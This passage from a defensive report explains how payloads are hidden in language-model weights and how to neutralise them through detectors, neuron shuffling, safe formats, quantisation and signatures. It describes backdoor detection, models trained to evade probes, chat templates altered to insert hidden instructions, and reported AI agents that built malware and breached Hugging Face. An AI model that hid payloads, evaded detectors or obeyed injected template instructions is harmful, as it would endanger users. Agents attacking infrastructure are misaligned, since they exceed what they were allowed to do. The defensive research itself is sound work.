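At least one probe detected each model, but using both raises the chance of a false alarm. The 5 per cent rate comes from repeated tests on unmodified models, so it may not apply to models fine-tuned for an honest purpose, which are the ones a defender would most need to tell apart from malicious models. Further training can also make an altered model evade both probes, although the researchers restored detection in all five cases by using more uniform test prompts.

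These probes would not find a payload that only an extractor reads. PermaNet, for example, leaves the model's computation unchanged apart from rounding, so the activations reveal nothing about the message.

### Detectors that ignore neuron order

Shuffling a model can break a detector that depends on where each number is stored. Wood and Stringer's global permutation reorders many of a language model's activations, so a probe trained before the shuffle would apply its weights to the wrong activations afterwards. The defender can fix this by reordering the probe's weights in the same way or by retraining it. A detector that examines the model's weights is harder to fix, because it has to work on models that have been shuffled in unknown ways. *Model X-Ray* turns weights into images in the order they are stored in the file, and its published tests don't include shuffled models.

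The solution is to use features that stay the same when neurons change places. The three-neuron network from the first section has incoming weights of (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0, 4), and outgoing weights of 2, 1 and −1. For each neuron, we can add the squares of the incoming weights and multiply the sum by the square of the outgoing weight. This gives 5 × 4 = 20, 10 × 1 = 10 and 16 × 1 = 16. The total is 46 whatever order the neurons are in. It also stays the same if someone doubles a neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing weight.

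A detector can learn which features to add up instead of using a fixed formula. It applies the same function φ to the weights wᵢ of each neuron, adds the results, and passes the total to another function ρ:

score = ρ(φ(w₁) + φ(w₂) + … + φ(wₙ)).

In deeper networks, the order of a neuron's incoming weights depends on the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so φ has to allow for that too. Other options are to sort the neurons before examining them or to train the detector on many shuffled copies of each model.

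Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. One of its methods, from the research institute SRI International, learns invariant features from a model's weights. The programme found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when the defender had a set of similar models for comparison. Weight analysis was much less effective on large, complex models, where the signs of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. TrojAI looked for backdoors, not stored payloads, but large language models also have the most room for payloads.

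The programme's other main approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. Reordering neurons doesn't affect a test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, since the shuffled model gives the same answers.

If hubs or users start to shuffle models routinely, detectors will more often encounter models whose neurons are in an unfamiliar order. An order-invariant detector would give the same result before and after a shuffle. Shuffling destroys a MaleficNet payload but leaves the altered values in the file, so a detector of this kind that recognised those values would still flag the model after it had become harmless. The warning could help to trace the supplier, but it would not show whether the payload was still readable.

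An order-invariant detector also can't find data stored in the order of the neurons, because it gives every order the same score.

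## What should a defender do with a downloaded model, and what does it cost?

Because detectors miss too many payloads, Wood and Stringer advise defenders to reorder the neurons in every model from an untrusted source. Reordering protects the user only if it happens before any code supplied with the model can read the weights.

1. Choose one exact version of the model. Download its weights and settings, but not its code.
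2. Check the file's hash and, if it has one, its signature.
3. Open the weights as data alone.
4. Reorder the neurons and confirm that every array of weights has moved.
5. Compare the new model's outputs with the original's.
6. Quantise the model if a smaller one would be useful.
7. Save the result as a new file, sign it, and keep the original off the machines that will run the model.
8. Run the model with trusted software that has no more access than it needs.

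A defender can easily forget to save the shuffled weights to a new file. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues shuffle the weights in memory when the model loads, and suggest that machine-learning libraries could do this by default. Shuffling only in memory would leave the original checkpoint on disk, where an extractor could read it.

### Opening the file as data

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file runs its instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call almost any Python function. A defender who loads an untrusted pickle file to reorder its weights may therefore run the supplier's code before reordering anything.

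Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, contains only the weights and a short description of each array, so loading it runs no code from the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that independent auditors have examined the format and that experts consider it secure. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, also stores weights as data.

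Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that the safetensors loader rejects a file unless its arrays fill it exactly. GGUF loaders, however, ignore anything after the last array. In November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights. Shuffling the neurons would not affect such a program, but copying only the weights and checked settings into a new file removes it. Düzgün released a tool that does this for GGUF files.

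All five models also had altered chat templates. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The altered templates added instructions the user never saw. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file. A defender should compare the template with the original developer's or replace it.

A data-only format doesn't remove payloads hidden in the weights; Wood and Stringer recovered their test image intact from a safetensors file. The format also doesn't protect a user who runs other code from the same repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the security firm JFrog's discovery of a fake Llama model whose accompanying code stole credentials. Anyone who allowed custom code would have run it before the software read any weights, so reordering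 the neurons would have come too late.

Turning off custom code is sensible but not always enough. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library that let a malicious repository run code even when custom code is turned off. A defender therefore also has to keep the loading software up to date, and should open unfamiliar models on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

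### How common are unsafe files?

In September 2025, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues described the use of safetensors or similar safe formats as "far from standard-practice". That March, Kellas and colleagues had found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. About 21 per cent of the models were available only as pickle.

Pickle files seem to be less common in newer models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent. The earlier survey included older models, many of which are still in use, so the difference doesn't mean that pickle use across the hub fell by four-fifths. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it, so a defender has to make sure to download the safetensors file.

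When a model is available only as pickle, a defender can use the restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. This loader allows only approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 pickle-only repositories and found that 15 per cent had at least one model that the loader would reject. Some other libraries turn off the restriction so that their models will load.

A defender who still needs a model stored in a pickle file can open it on a machine with no network connection or secrets, copy the weights into a safetensors file, and wipe the machine. Code in the pickle file could still run there and alter the weights, but the new file would contain only data, and the defender would reorder the model's neurons before using it.

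Figures for malicious files vary widely because they measure different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. These are unconfirmed warnings from a security company, and such warnings are often wrong. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Düzgün's five models are confirmed attacks, but that scan looked only for particular methods in one format. Neither Protect AI's count nor Düzgün's shows how many models have payloads in their weights.

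### The cost of rounding

Shuffling neurons changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

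Wood and Stringer measured the effect on 500 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each position in a sentence, they compared the next-token predictions of the original model with those of a shuffled copy. They tested five random shuffles of each model.

They recorded how often the two versions ranked the same token first. They also calculated the divergence between their predicted probabilities, the measure used in the previous section to compare clean and altered files. They based it on the original's 1,000 most likely tokens and averaged it over all positions.

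The table shows the worst of the five shuffles at the models' usual 16-bit precision. It also includes Q8_0, the mild eight-bit quantisation mentioned earlier, for comparison.

| Model | Same top token after shuffling | Divergence after shuffling | Divergence after Q8_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 98.7% | 0.00058 | 0.0021 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6% | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% | 0.00087 | 0.0018 |
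| Codestral 22B | 98.7% | 0.00045 | 0.0010 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.9% | 0.0031 | Not tested |

These divergences are small. If a model gave two tokens a probability of 50 per cent each, a divergence of 0.00058 (using natural logarithms) would correspond to a change to about 51.7 and 48.3 per cent, and a divergence of 0.0019 to about 53.1 and 46.9 per cent.

Shuffling changed the predicted probabilities less than Q8_0 did in three of the four models that allow a comparison. Mistral is the exception, and Wood and Stringer don't explain why. GPT-OSS's probabilities changed the most, perhaps because it is a mixture of experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can make the router choose the other one, which changes the calculation much more than a rounding error normally would.

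Even when two versions of a model agree on 98.7 per cent of tokens, most of their long answers can differ, because each token affects the ones that follow. If the disagreements were independent and spread evenly, two versions of TinyLlama that always wrote their top token would produce the same 200-token answer only about 7 per cent of the time (0.987²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07). The changed answers wouldn't necessarily be worse, because rounding usually changes the top token only when two tokens were almost equally likely. But Wood and Stringer did not test complete answers, so a defender with a demanding application should repeat its own quality and safety tests after shuffling.

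The differences almost disappear at higher precision. For TinyLlama, the average divergence fell from about 0.0005 at 16 bits to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at 32 bits and 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ at 64 bits. Running a model at 32 bits doubles the memory needed for the weights, from about 14 GB to 28 GB for Mistral 7B, so few users would do it just to avoid these small changes.

A short test at 32-bit precision is useful even if the model will run at 16-bit. The original and shuffled versions should give almost identical predictions, so a noticeable difference probably means the software failed to reorder some arrays together. At 16-bit precision, ordinary rounding could hide a small mistake of this kind.

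### Quantisation as a defence

Quantisation also changes the weights, and many users already do it to save memory. It replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited set of values. This destroys data hidden in the low-order bits and, according to Wood and Stringer, the data that PermaNet stores in the order of neurons.

The evidence on MaleficNet is much weaker. Gilkarov and Dubin write at one point that quantisation "seems to work" against it, but nobody has reported testing this.

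The invented example from the second section gives a reason to doubt that rounding the weights would remove a hidden signal. In that example, 10,000 weights, each about 20 units in size, together carry a signal of 10,000 units against a background of 2,000. Suppose the largest weights are 100 units and a defender rounds every weight to one of 255 evenly spaced values. The typical rounding error is about 0.23 units, which hardly changes the background.

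Rounding each weight to one of 15 values, roughly what four bits allow, adds a typical error of about 4.1 units. The background rises to √(20² + 4.1²) × 100, or about 2,040 units, while the signal stays close to 10,000. Rounding erases many of the individual changes, but others push a weight to the next value, which makes up for the lost ones on average.

Real quantisation methods are more complicated than this, and an extractor written for 16-bit weights might fail just because the file format has changed. But a supplier who expected quantisation could design an extractor that converts the weights back. Until someone tests quantised MaleficNet models, a defender shouldn't count on quantisation alone to remove such a payload.

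How much quantization changes a model's output depends on the method as well as the number of bits. On TinyLlama, LLM.int8(), another eight-bit method, kept the same top token at 93.2 per cent of positions, compared with 97.6 per cent for Q8_0, and its divergence of 0.016 was almost eight times that of Q8_0. A six-bit method had a still higher divergence of 0.021 on TinyLlama, and 0.10 on Mistral.

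Training a model to tolerate low precision would allow heavier rounding. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did not test this as a defence and think it would take too much computing power to use on every downloaded checkpoint.

A defender who wants the protection of both reordering and quantisation should reorder first. Many quantised formats give a group of neighbouring weights a shared scale, so moving individual weights between groups later would mean rounding them again. If a model is available only in quantised form, the defender can convert it to 16 bits, reorder it and quantise it again, but this loses some more accuracy. Starting from the original developer's 16-bit version avoids that loss.

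### Models the tool does not recognise

A reordering tool must move certain arrays together, and these differ between architectures, so each new architecture needs its own version of the tool. Even a small difference can matter. For example, Wood and Stringer's standard method missed the biases in GPT-OSS.

Some models with unfamiliar names have an ordinary design. If the weights fit a standard implementation exactly and the model works normally in it, the defender can use the shuffling tool for that design and ignore the supplier's code. Otherwise, the tool should stop rather than skip layers it doesn't recognise, because a partly shuffled model could be mistaken for a fully shuffled one.

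| Option | Evidence so far | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the symmetries from the computation graph | Kozyra and Bronstein's program does this for ordinary networks, but nobody appears to have tested it against payloads | Unusual layers may need further work |
| Insert reordering steps | Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues destroyed MaleficNet payloads in five ResNets | The ResNets ran 26 to 48 per cent slower |
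| Retrain the model | Only 1 of 20 tests on ResNets destroyed the payload | It needs data and usually fails |
| Distil it into a new network | No published test against a payload, but the new network has fresh weights | It costs about as much as training from scratch |
| Run it in isolation | A standard security precaution, with no published test against these payloads | The payload stays in the model |
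| Refuse it | None needed | The user loses the model |

A computation graph lists the operations a model performs and the arrays each one uses. If software can use this graph to find the permissible shuffles for many kinds of model, that will be the best option in the long run. The analysis must not run the supplier's code on an ordinary machine, because that would expose the defender to the danger the analysis is meant to prevent.

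Inserted reordering steps have the best experimental support of the options available now, although only in ResNets. They require the defender to store the reverse permutations with the new model, so a compensated shuffle is better wherever the defender can work out how to do it.

Isolating the model is worthwhile whatever else the defender does. A model that only answers questions can run without internet access or permission to read other files, which limits the harm an extracted payload could do. An AI agent that sends email or edits files needs more access, so isolation protects its user less.

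Most organisations lose little by refusing an unfamiliar model, because a familiar one will do the same job. If none will, the most defensible choice is to insert reordering steps and isolate the model.

### Hashes, signatures and records

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a short code calculated from every byte of a file. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are identical for all practical purposes. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) used a hash to identify a copy of one of Düzgün's malicious files on Ollama, another service that distributes models, without downloading the model. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then, but the Ollama copy was still available. A hash can identify a known malicious file, but it can't show that a new file is safe.

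A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against someone impersonating a well-known developer, if the developer signs its models and the defender has the right public key. It doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who can sign an infected model. An honest developer may also unknowingly sign a model that contains a payload from an earlier checkpoint.

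The defender should get the public key from somewhere other than the hub that hosts the model, because an intruder who could replace the model might also be able to replace a hash or key published beside it. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reports that AI agents breached Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

A defender should approve one exact version of a model, not its name. In Düzgün's largest case, the supplier rewrote the chat templates days after uploading the models. Someone who checked an early version and then downloaded the latest one would have received a different template.

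A provenance record lists a model's origins, such as its base model, training data, software and later changes. Signatures on the entries show who made each claim. The record can help an investigator find other models that share an infected ancestor. However, its accuracy depends on the people who wrote it, and a supplier who hides a payload can leave that step out.

Reordering changes the file's hash, so the original signature no longer matches. The defender has to check that signature before reordering and sign the new file with their own key afterwards. The new signature shows that the file came through the defender's process. The accompanying record should contain the original hash, the version of the reordering tool, a list of the arrays that were reordered and the results of the output comparison.

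The record of the shuffle should not contain the permutation or the random seed that produced it, because anyone who obtained either could restore the original order. An auditor with a copy of the original model doesn't need them, and can match the neurons by their weights to check that the shuffle only reordered them. A supplier who obtained the shuffled file could match the neurons in the same way and write a new extractor for it, so an organisation should keep its shuffled copy private.

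Researchers may identify a downloaded file as malicious after the model is in service. The hash they publish won't match the shuffled version, but an organisation that kept the original hash can still find out which of its models came from that file.
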